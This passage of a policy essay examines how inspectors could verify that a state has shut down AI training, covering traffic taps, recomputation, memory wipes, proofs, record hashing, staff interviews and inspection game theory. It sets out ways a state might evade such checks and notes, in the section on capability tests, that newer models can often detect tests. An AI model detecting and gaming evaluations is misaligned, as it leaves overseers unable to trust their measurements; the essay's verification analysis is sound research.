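If an answer has 1,000 tokens at two bytes each, three million false answers carry 6 gigabytes. That is less than half a percent of the gradient that one copy of DeepSeek-R1 would send in a single training step, and a training run has thousands of steps. This result doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so a state can't hide training by serving more customers.

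This works only if honest machines give matching answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the same model can give slightly different results on different chips, or on the same chips when they add numbers in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking an AI provider's work, handles this by accepting small numerical differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the differences by using whole numbers, so that every honest machine produces identical bits. However, its tests compared honest machines with one another and did not include an operator trying to cheat.

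The tolerance for mismatches can matter more than the sample size. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes leave about 1 percent of output unexplained. In the example, that is ten million answers a day, or 20 gigabytes. If a state could pass off false answers as rounding differences, it could send out more data in one day than it could over the whole life of the agreement under exact matching before its chance of being caught reached 95 percent. Cutting the unexplained share to 0.01 percent would help inspectors more than checking a hundred times as many answers.

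The recording equipment is affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at a data center's outer boundary would cost under 0.01 percent as much as the center itself, and taps on its internal links about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the hardware firm Amodo tested whether a recorder could keep up with a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. An ordinary server processor kept up when packets were a realistic size but fell behind when they were very small. A specialized network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Each link would need roughly one server, and data centers are already installing links four times as fast.

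What the taps can rule out depends on where they are placed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts them at the outer boundary, where they make it hard to get the results of secret training out but don't directly prevent the training. This is useful only if guards also stop anyone from carrying out a disk and data can't leave by a route the taps don't cover. Taps between the racks would provide a second check but cost more.

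### Erasing the memory

A training run has to store the results it builds up over weeks. If inspectors regularly had the state erase everything in a rack and reload only approved models, a secret run would lose its progress unless the state had already moved the results elsewhere. At one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 out of a rack would take almost eight days, even at one byte per weight. A daily wipe would also interrupt the 40-day run inside a single rack that traffic limits can't detect.

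Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way for a state to prove to inspectors that it has erased a machine. The inspectors send a short starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough new numbers to fill all its memory. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each reply. That is long enough to look up a number but too short to recalculate it, so a machine that has kept something else in that space will fail the test. The state has to wipe everything at the same time, or it could move hidden data from one disk to another.

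Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and erased about 95 percent of its working memory and all of an attached disk. It then measured the method's speed on server hardware and estimated from this that wiping the working memory of one tray of a modern AI rack would take about 43 minutes. If the state did this once a day, it would lose 3 percent of its computing time.

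The disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill a single one-terabyte drive. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes would take about a day, which is too slow for a daily check, though writing to several drives at once might shorten the time. Another solution would be to keep the disks outside the racks, but that would require rearranging the data center.

Some memory also survives the wipe. Amodo expects a stripped-down operating system to leave less than one gigabyte untouched. But solid-state drives have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and on one reading of Amodo's estimates this totals more than 100 terabytes in a full rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that a compact hidden model could fit in 0.005 percent of a rack's chip memory, so a wipe has to cover more than 99.99 percent of that memory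 to rule one out.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Recomputation requires a computer that both sides trust with the state's models and its users' messages. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. This cryptographic method lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. The state could prove that a particular answer came from an approved model without showing inspectors the model or the answer.

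Producing a proof takes vastly more computing than the calculation it covers, so the state could again prove only a random sample. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing as the token it covers, and the state sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs. It could then prove one token in a billion. A cheat could replace about three billion tokens before having a 95 percent chance of being caught. At two bytes each, those tokens would carry 6 gigabytes, the same as in the earlier example. If each proof must also cover the thousands of earlier tokens in a conversation, it could take thousands of times more computing, and the state could prove far fewer tokens with the same share of its computing.

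Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical at frontier scale. They want developers to be able to prove how much computing a training run used, rather than just report it as they do now. This would help a coalition that allows small training runs and wants to confirm their size. But a proof about a declared run cannot rule out an undeclared one on the next rack. To show that a state is not training, the proofs would have to account for everything that leaves the racks, so inspectors would still need the taps.

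### Compartmentalization

Inspectors who recompute an answer still have to decide whether the program behind it was inference or disguised training. A 2026 proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, is meant to let them do this without reading the program. It defines a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks, and describes protocols for checking whether a data center's work has it.

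Roughly, work is compartmentalized if it divides into many separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Every job must be reproducible from its own input and a fixed copy of the model and code, which the state commits to in advance. Nothing may carry over from one job to the next except through the recorded inputs.

Inference easily meets this definition. Even a request of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes. Because the answer depends on the request and the fixed model, the rack doesn't need to store its answers to previous users.

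A training run fails the inspectors' check because its final weights depend on all the data it has processed, so inspectors would need the entire training set to reproduce them from the starting point. For a run on a trillion tokens, that is a million times as much input as the longest request, and the computing needed would exceed the limit by a similar factor.

If a state tried to hide a training run by splitting it into small steps that each look like a separate job, every step would still start from the weights that the previous step produced. Those weights are not in the fixed copy, so they would have to count as input. Lucid Computing puts the data that training must keep at 8 to 16 bytes per weight. For DeepSeek-R1, that is 5 to 11 terabytes, or millions of times the size of the longest request. Compression would narrow the gap, but closing it would require shrinking the data by a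 factor of millions.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a data center could not pass the checks while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to pass them. That would be a considerable advantage over traffic limits, which depend on the algorithms people use today. However, the argument covers only frontier training. Smaller runs carry less data from step to step, so a coalition with a strict limit on training would have to set the allowed job size much lower, which might interfere with ordinary services. The protocols also can't check traffic that never passed through a tap.

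### When training looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve models that have finished their main training, and a state that closes its program would still own such models. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference.

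The main objection to the checks, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is that a state could use its monitored data centers to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning and a much smaller number of undeclared chips to adjust the weights. The essay argues that the current prototypes would hardly slow down a state that had hidden even 5 percent of its chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that traffic limits may not be effective against reinforcement learning, which they did not test.

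The essay proposes three stricter measures and expects any one of them to make such training impractical with today's algorithms. One is for inspectors to check that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of a data center's computing or memory, leaving little for secret attempts. They would recompute a sample of answers, measure the computing this takes, scale the figure up to all the declared work, and compare the result with the racks' capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters as one way to estimate the total.

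Another measure is to wipe the racks every few minutes. The model changes as it learns, so the state has to keep sending new weights to the racks that generate the attempts. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a small model of 3 gigabytes would take more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe would erase it before it finished. Wipes now take at least 43 minutes, so doing them every few minutes won't be practical for some time.

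The remaining measure would reduce the unexplained share of output from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, leaving too few usable attempts to learn from. Nobody had demonstrated any of the three measures at the required level when the essay appeared, though its author later judged it feasible to develop them at short notice. The essay estimates that getting around them would take at least a year, unless AI systems were by then inventing new training methods quickly.

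A state that has really closed its program has little need to change its models, so it can also give the coalition a fixed list of the models it runs and accept a long notice period before adding to it. Each round of reinforcement learning produces new weights, and outputs generated with them would not match any model on the list. The state would give up quick improvements to its public services, and the coalition would need to allow some fine-tuning for repairs. But a state that insisted on replacing its large models every week would be hard to distinguish from one still training them.

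The objection also depends on how many chips the state could have hidden. If the chip balance shows that these are at most a fraction of a percent, the state has far less capacity for adjusting the weights, and the checks on declared data centers don't have to compensate for as much.

### What exists in December 2026

| Check | What people have built or tested | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
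| Traffic limits | Software monitoring on two machines | A tamper-resistant version in a working data center |
| Recording traffic | One 400-gigabit link on a test bench | Recording every link with devices both sides trust |
| Recomputation | Prototypes with honest operators; a pilot under construction | Reliable detection of a dishonest state |
| Memory wipes | A very small computer; speed measurements on server parts | A full rack, including its disks |
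| Zero-knowledge proofs | Designs for frontier training | Affordable proofs for frontier models |
| Compartmentalization | Protocols and an argument that they work | Use in a working data center |

In the pilot listed in the table, Amodo is combining network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which version of a model is running seems tractable with current methods, and that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

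Experts disagree about how soon inspectors will be able to reliably distinguish training from inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the division of computing between the two verifiable now or soon. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably circumvent checks built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress. Both can be right, because distinguishing training from inference is much easier on a cooperative company's machines than where a government controls the building, the staff and the equipment, which is the case a coalition should plan for.

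Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules for data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, including designing and installing special hardware. Until then, a state that closed its program today would have to rely on cruder measures, such as removing the fast cables between its racks, accepting traffic limits and letting inspectors stay on site. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programs need relatively little preparation, so the coalition could begin by interviewing the people who used to run the training.

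## What can be shown about the staff, records and models left behind?

After a data center closes, inspectors can use its staff and records to show that a known research group has broken up and that the group's declared history is consistent. But no evidence can show that nobody kept a copy of the model weights, so a coalition has to assume that the state still has its last model. A state that also kept its chips and engineers could probably restart within weeks, much faster than inspectors could finish checking that it had stopped.

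### Where the researchers went

Inspectors would start with a list of names, part of which is already public for some models. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Google's Gemini. The state's payrolls would add the technicians and managers whom such papers leave out.

| Evidence | What it could show | How a secret program could look the same |
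|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Separate accounts of the shutdown agree in detail | Staff rehearse their answers |
| New employment | Named people now do other work | Some of the jobs are a cover |
| Publications | Researchers are active in other fields | The secret team publishes nothing, or only harmless papers |
| Contact with former colleagues | Nobody has dropped out of sight | Team members keep up their old friendships |

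Inspectors are more likely to uncover a secret program if they interview all the former staff instead of a sample. Suppose 50 of a disbanded group's 500 members secretly carry on, and each of the 50 has a 10 percent chance of giving the secret away in an interview. Interviewing 40 members chosen at random would expose somebody about a third of the time. Interviewing all 500 would do so more than 99 percent of the time, if the 50 slip up independently. The chance is lower if they have rehearsed together, and close to zero if the state recruited its secret team from outside the 500.

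A new job is stronger evidence when the employer is abroad or independent of the state, because a ministry can't easily arrange a false post at a foreign university. Publication records are harder to interpret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. But AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a former employee's silence is much weaker evidence of secret government work than it was then. Former colleagues may know things that don't appear in journals. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program unnoticed.

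Researchers disagree about how much interviews and whistleblower programs can show. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a cheating state would use loyal staff and because counting every person who might know something is far harder than counting chips. Both views are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Interviews can give good evidence that a known group has dissolved, but much weaker evidence that no unknown group has replaced it.

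### A catalog of 28 mechanisms

Inspectors can't rely on chip counts to catch research, as opposed to large training runs. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually need more chips, but it could make a lot of progress first.

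The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking that researchers obey a ban: eight aimed at covert projects, twelve at declared organizations, five at the use of declared chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher left out the least promising mechanisms and ranked the rest within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. The drawbacks include lost privacy, the research still needed and the difficulty of putting a mechanism in place. The benefit is how well a mechanism would work against three kinds of violator: a state's secret project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic. The ranking is one researcher's judgment and is not based on measurements.

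For covert projects, the catalog puts whistleblowers and intelligence gathering first. Several of the other mechanisms would suit a program that has officially closed:

- **Interviews.** The researcher's own government might oversee them to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from the inspectors, but it would also discourage candor.
- **International search warrants.** A judge appointed with the host state's consent could approve searches of buildings, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may find a trail.
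- **Signed statements.** Five or more employees from different divisions would attest that no banned research is under way. This is cheap, but Scher thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary.
- **Review of permitted training.** If a secret team develops a better method on a few chips, it will want to use the method on the large, monitored clusters. Inspectors who review the code there could spot a technique that nobody has published.
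- **Capability tests.** If a closed program's models keep improving, somebody is still working on them.

Many of the mechanisms aren't ready for use. The paper includes most checks on chip use among these, along with methods for proving what data a model was trained on. Capability tests are unreliable because newer models can often detect tests, and nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

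Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression, and that some may prove undesirable on closer study, but he doesn't sort the catalog into acceptable and unacceptable methods. His clearest disagreement with Baker and colleagues is over lie detection. Scher proposes funding research into it because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse, and a coalition that included authoritarian governments would have good reason to do the same.

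Scher guesses that a ban would cut the worldwide frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly by criminalizing the work and deterring investors. But a ban on human researchers matters less once AI systems can do the research themselves, and he expects them to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret program would then need chips and a capable model but few staff, so few people could reveal it.

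### Rebuilding the history from records

A training program's budgets and purchase orders show what it bought, and its electricity bills show how heavily it used its machines. A job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks, logs who used which chips and when. Training logs record a model's progress step by step, and a code repository records every change to the code, with dates and names. No known inspection has rebuilt an AI program's history from such records, but the case of South Africa's enrichment plant shows how the method would work.

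Suppose a state declares a data center with 20,000 H100s. According to its scheduler log for March, the chips were busy 60 percent of the time. The electricity bill, after allowing for cooling and idle machines, implies they were busy 85 percent of the time. The difference equals 5,000 chips working all month, which could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the strictest proposed limit on a training run, but only half a percent of the loosest.

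The gap could have an innocent cause, such as a faulty meter or a batch of crashed jobs missing from the log. So the inspectors check the code repository, where an engineer noted on 14 March that a repair had worked on run 212. The declared list of runs skips from 211 to 213. An invoice shows that the program bought extra storage the same week. None of these records proves much alone, but the inspectors can use them together to decide which run to ask about and whom to interview.

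To hide run 212, a forger would have to change the scheduler log, the list of runs, the repository and every backup, and then make them agree with a bill held by another company. Records kept by outsiders are therefore the most valuable, unless the state controls those outsiders, as it does in the many countries where the government owns the electricity company.

Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because a state can forge documents. Forgery is riskier, though, when employees are free to report it. They also suggest checking whether the declared work makes sense. For example, if an AI company says it used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, inspectors should ask who requested the forecasts.

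Cross-checking records works best on the organization that kept them. A separate secret team would have its own records, so the declared program's records would reveal it only if the two had shared something, such as staff, chips or code.

### What an early hash can fix in place

Inspectors may not see a log until years after it was written, which gives a state time to edit it. To show that it hasn't, the state can publish a cryptographic hash of the log now, keep the log itself secret, and hand it over later. A hash is a short code computed from a file, the kind of digital fingerprint that the IAEA took of Iraqi hard drives. Nobody can feasibly work out a file from its hash or construct a second file with the same hash, so if the log still matches the published hash, it has not changed since the hash was published.

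*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes such a scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites. Inspectors fix the date by giving the state a random number, which the state adds to the file before computing the hash. The state can't have computed the hash before it received the number, and once it has published the hash, it can't change the file.

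The scheme also lets a state reveal its declaration one piece at a time. It divides the map of North Korea into about 151,000 grid points and gives each one an entry. Most entries record that nothing is there. The state hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code represents the whole map. If another government later suspects a site, the state can reveal the entry for that location and no others. The entry shows whether the state declared the site from the start or committed itself years earlier to the claim that nothing was there. A list of data centers could work the same way.

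A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that its contents are true. A state could invent a log and then hash it, so inspectors still have to visit the sites and compare the logs with other evidence. A hash also can't recover a file that the state has lost or reveal a record that the state never included.

A state that hashes all its records on the day it announces closure may already have spent months forging them. If it had been hashing each day's scheduler log since long before then, it would have had to forge the logs day by day, without knowing which bills, invoices or witnesses inspectors would later compare them with. The June 2026 catalog includes a signed ledger of an organization's code for later audit, which a developer could start keeping now. Hash methods sometimes fail. For example, researchers have produced two different documents with the same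 hash under SHA-1, an old standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several methods, with each side choosing one it trusts, so that the result is secure as long as at least one of them is.

### Why nobody can show that the weights are gone

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers routinely create many copies during training because they spread the model over many chips and save snapshots. Even tamper-proof logs of every file transfer would not prove that all copies were gone, since someone with access to the hardware might recover the weights by measuring the physical signals that chips give off. The developer is better placed to do this than any outside thief.

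Watching a state delete its weights is therefore almost no evidence that they no longer exist. A cheating state would be willing to delete every copy but one, so inspectors are about as likely to see the deletion whether or not the state is cheating. A memory wipe can show that a particular machine is empty, but not that no copy is stored on a drive elsewhere. Cryptography doesn't help either. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes proofs that a model's answers come from a certified version from which the owner has removed certain data, but it puts the physical deletion of the earlier weights outside its scope. Libya's weapon drawings posed the same problem, except that Libya had no means of using them.

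A coalition has three partial substitutes for deletion. One is custody, in which the state keeps its working copies only in monitored data centers, where inspectors limit how much data can leave. This makes new copies harder to take, but Barnett points out that someone may have removed the weights before the monitoring began.

The state can also disclose its last model by letting outsiders test it and recording a hash of the weights. The coalition then knows what the state could do with a hidden copy, and has a baseline for judging whether the state's models improve later. Publishing the weights would end any secret advantage, but it would also give everyone else the model. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

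The remaining option is to accept that the state will keep its last model and plan for it. How tolerable this is depends on the model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people go on using existing models, and Barnett defends this by arguing that these models are not catastrophically dangerous. But if a model could do AI research, the state could continue the program just by running it, and Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Acceptance combined with custody seems the most realistic policy for weaker models. For a model that can do research, the coalition would also need to monitor what people use it for, including on small clusters.

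### How quickly could the program restart?

Restart time depends mainly on the slowest part that the state has to replace.

| What the state still has | What it must replace | Rough time to resume training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, site, staff, weights | Software settings and any cables that inspectors removed | Days to weeks |
| Chips, staff, weights | A large site | Four months to two years |
| Staff, weights | Chips and a large site | The same, or longer if sellers refuse |
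| Weights and published methods | Chips, a large site and a team | Longer still |

The four-month figure is Finke's, for the fastest construction so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives about two years as the typical time for a gigawatt site. The other entries are judgments, and nobody has measured how long a scattered team takes to regroup. Under a strict training limit, the times in the two middle rows could fall to weeks, because a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building.

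Better methods also reduce the computing a state would need for training. The usual estimate is that this requirement falls roughly threefold each year, based on 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the computing needed halved every 8.4 months over that period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

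Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, and settled on an estimate of about 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. It measured the compute needed to reach a level that somebody else had already reached, which is close to what a restarting state would be doing.

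Suppose a state closes its program after a training run of 10^26 FLOP and two years later wants to match the result on 5,000 hidden H100s.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 19 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 64 days |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 6 days |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 35 hours |

The faster rates probably overstate what a small secret program could achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In one comparison, the transformer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in a tiny experiment and 26 in one thirty times larger. A program with few chips would gain less from such methods than a company with many. Progress would also slow if an agreement restricted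 research, because there would be fewer new methods to copy.

Any weights the state kept would help it rebuild. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of the computing. The new model usually stays below its teacher's level, so distillation is better for recovering a lost capability with less computing than for moving beyond it. A threefold fall in the computing needed is the estimate with the longest record, but a coalition would be prudent to plan for tenfold, since an underestimate could let a training run finish before anyone thought it possible.

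The table shows only how soon the state could match its old model. That model would still be at the frontier if every country had stopped, but far behind if others had continued. The computing used for frontier training has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

Verification takes much longer than restarting. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program to make a few important data centers verifiable would take about a year, and a fuller system one to three years. Accounting for South Africa's uranium took nearly two years, even with a cooperative government. A state that kept its chips and staff could restart many times in that period, so a finding that it had stopped could be out of date within weeks.

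The coalition therefore needs to keep checking after the verdict, at intervals shorter than the time a restart would take. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors face a similar constraint, because the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often they must visit. Suppose a restart takes 60 days, with three weeks to prepare and 39 days to train, and each visit during that period has an independent 80 percent chance of detecting it. Monthly visits would give inspectors two chances and catch the restart 96 percent of the time. Visits every six months would catch it only 27 percent of the time.

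A state can also lengthen its own restart time, most effectively by giving up what takes longest to replace. Under a loose training limit, dismantling the large sites would add at least four months, and inspectors might see the rebuilding. Under a strict limit, removing the surplus chips would matter more. The coalition could not count on any added delay from deleting the weights.

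## Why might an honest state hold back evidence, or a coalition reject it?

A state that has closed its program may still turn inspectors away, behaving much like a state that is hiding something. Access that lets inspectors confirm the closure may also show a rival where the state is weak. The state may also doubt that the coalition will keep its side of the bargain once there is nothing left to find.

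### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could save money by agreeing on limits, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections. To explain why states so often refuse inspections, they model one state that might arm and another that might monitor it.

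1. A state will arm in secret if it expects to gain more than it would lose by getting caught. An agreement therefore needs some minimum chance of detection, which is higher if a secret program would succeed quickly or shift the balance of power a lot.
2. If spies and satellites already provide that chance, the two sides can agree without inspections.
3. If they don't, the state has to open up. But inspectors may then see other things, such as weak defenses, that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.
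4. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum.
5. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Suppose the coalition needs a 70 percent chance of catching a secret program, but the state can't safely allow inspections that would give more than a 50 percent chance. They will fail to agree even if the state doesn't intend to cheat.

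The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that enough access would make detecting cheating nearly certain, which is plausible for factories but not for copied model weights.

The trade-off is worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it. Limits on large warships were easier to agree on because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors.

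Iraq also had reason to refuse inspections that could endanger Saddam Hussein. The security office that concealed its weapons programs also protected him, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors who learned how the office worked, or how guards moved around his palaces, would have learned how to get past his security. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security. Kelley notes that nobody has found a weapons factory in the palaces. At the time, senior US officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

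A refusal is weaker evidence of cheating when honest states would often refuse too. Suppose 90 percent of cheating rulers would keep inspectors out of their palaces, and 70 percent of honest rulers would do the same because they feared a coup. A refusal would then raise the neutral observer's estimate that the state is cheating from 30 percent to only 36 percent. If 90 percent of cheating states but only 10 percent of honest ones would close an ordinary warehouse to inspectors, a refusal there would raise the estimate from 30 percent to 79 percent. A coalition should therefore draw its conclusions mainly from refusals at places where the state has little else to protect.

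### What AI inspections would expose

Recomputing a model's answers carries some risk of exposing the state's model and its users' messages, both of which are valuable to a rival. Traffic fingerprints and isolated computers reduce that risk.

Other plans would expose more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that under the scenario governments could read AI traffic as plain text. The scenario allows some services that store no user data, but according to the critique, it caps the fully protected consumer services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a millionth of the cap on computing without such protection. If businesses and political campaigns come to rely on AI for advice, governments that read this traffic would learn most of their plans.

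Someone replying for the project below the critique conceded that the plan would still work with far more unrecorded use. The critic mainly worries about governments reading their own citizens' messages. If foreign inspectors could read them too, a state would also have a security reason to refuse.

Military sites are likely to be the hardest to open to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for an attack. A state that wants to prove it has stopped training should therefore move its AI chips off military bases before inspections begin.

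### When doubt protects a weak state

Coe and Vaynman's honest state would like to prove that it is unarmed but can't do so safely. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) describes a big power that doesn't know whether a small one has acquired advanced weapons. Here the proof itself is dangerous, because some big powers would attack if they knew that the small one had not acquired them.

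A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works.

| | State is armed | State is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | Rival −4, state −5 | Rival +2, state −10 |
| Rival holds back | Rival −2, state 0 | Rival 0, state 0 |

This rival attacks only if it thinks the state is less than 50 percent likely to be armed. An unarmed state is therefore safe while the rival puts that chance at 50 percent or higher, and it loses 10 if inspectors show that it is unarmed.

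Now suppose the state can try to arm, with an 80 percent chance of success, but loses 1 by trying. If inspectors will reveal the result, it will try, because it then expects to lose 3 (1 for trying, plus a 20 percent chance of losing 10) rather than 10 for sure. The rival expects to lose 1.2. If the state keeps inspectors out whether or not it is armed, either side would do worse by being predictable. In equilibrium, the state is armed half the time and the rival attacks a quarter of the time. The state then expects to lose 2.5 and the rival 1, so both do slightly better than with inspections, and the chance that the state has weapons falls from 80 percent to 50.

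The result depends on the cost of arming. At a cost of 2, the state expects to lose 5 if it preserves the doubt and 4 if it accepts inspections, so it would prefer inspections, while the rival would still prefer doubt. At a cost of 9, the state wouldn't arm even if inspectors were sure to reveal that it was defenseless, so the rival has nothing to gain from doubt.

In the full model, big powers differ in how much they want to attack. Doves never attack and hawks always do, so neither needs to know whether the small power is armed. Both do at least as well when this is in doubt, because doubt makes the small power less likely to arm. Opportunists attack only if they think they can win easily, and they may want inspections. Doubt protects the small power when it is unarmed but endangers it when it is armed, because some opportunists will attack in the mistaken belief that it is unarmed.

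Baliga and Sjöström explain why an armed state might stay silent about its weapons, even though it might seem to have every reason to show them. They assume a small chance that the state is reckless and might share the weapons with terrorists. Revealing the weapons could convince the big power that the state is reckless, and so provoke an attack.

The model also assumes that inspections are cheap and never wrong, and that the big power can't commit to leaving an unarmed state alone. The first assumption is a simplification, but the argument depends on the second. If the big power could make a binding promise, the small power could safely admit it was unarmed.

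Baliga and Sjöström open with the example of Saddam Hussein, whose motives are disputed. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence he kept up doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. Baliga and Sjöström's model seems to fit an abandoned AI program less well than a nuclear one. Doubt would protect the state only if its rivals believed that a hidden AI model could seriously harm an attacker. If a coalition had stopped its own training, its suspicion might provoke the attack that the state wanted to deter.

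### Inspectors who were also spies

Iraq's suspicion of the inspectors had some basis. UNSCOM, the first UN inspection body there, borrowed its staff from governments. Kelley writes that nearly all the Americans on the early nuclear inspections belonged to the US intelligence community. Western intelligence officers in Bahrain briefed inspectors on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. The nuclear team's findings, daily reports and photographs routinely went to the Security Council's five permanent members.

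Two eavesdropping operations did more damage. UNSCOM's leaders knew about one, called Shake the Tree, which listened to the radios of the Iraqi units that were hiding evidence. Inspectors at first carried radio scanners around the country in backpacks, according to Time magazine. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman the material about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used what it learned about Saddam's security services to help choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

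The Washington Post article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) describes the other operation, which UNSCOM did not know about. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to collect the tapes in person. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector said, "We don't have an interest in the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

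Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM at the time, found it hard to believe because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart. Gellman's official sources said the US government had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections, but went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

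The reports came after the inspections had stopped, but they made it much harder to restart them. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, was already under attack in the Security Council, and in February 1999 he announced that he would not seek another term. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* reports that a UN spokesman told reporters the allegations, if true, would damage the organization's disarmament work worldwide. Any state that wants to keep inspectors out can now cite this case, and a coalition can't simply dismiss the excuse.

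### A coalition that can't commit itself

A state that hands over its equipment and records gives up most of its bargaining power before the coalition delivers the reward. If the coalition's members then prefer to keep their money or leave their sanctions in place, they can do so however strong the evidence is.

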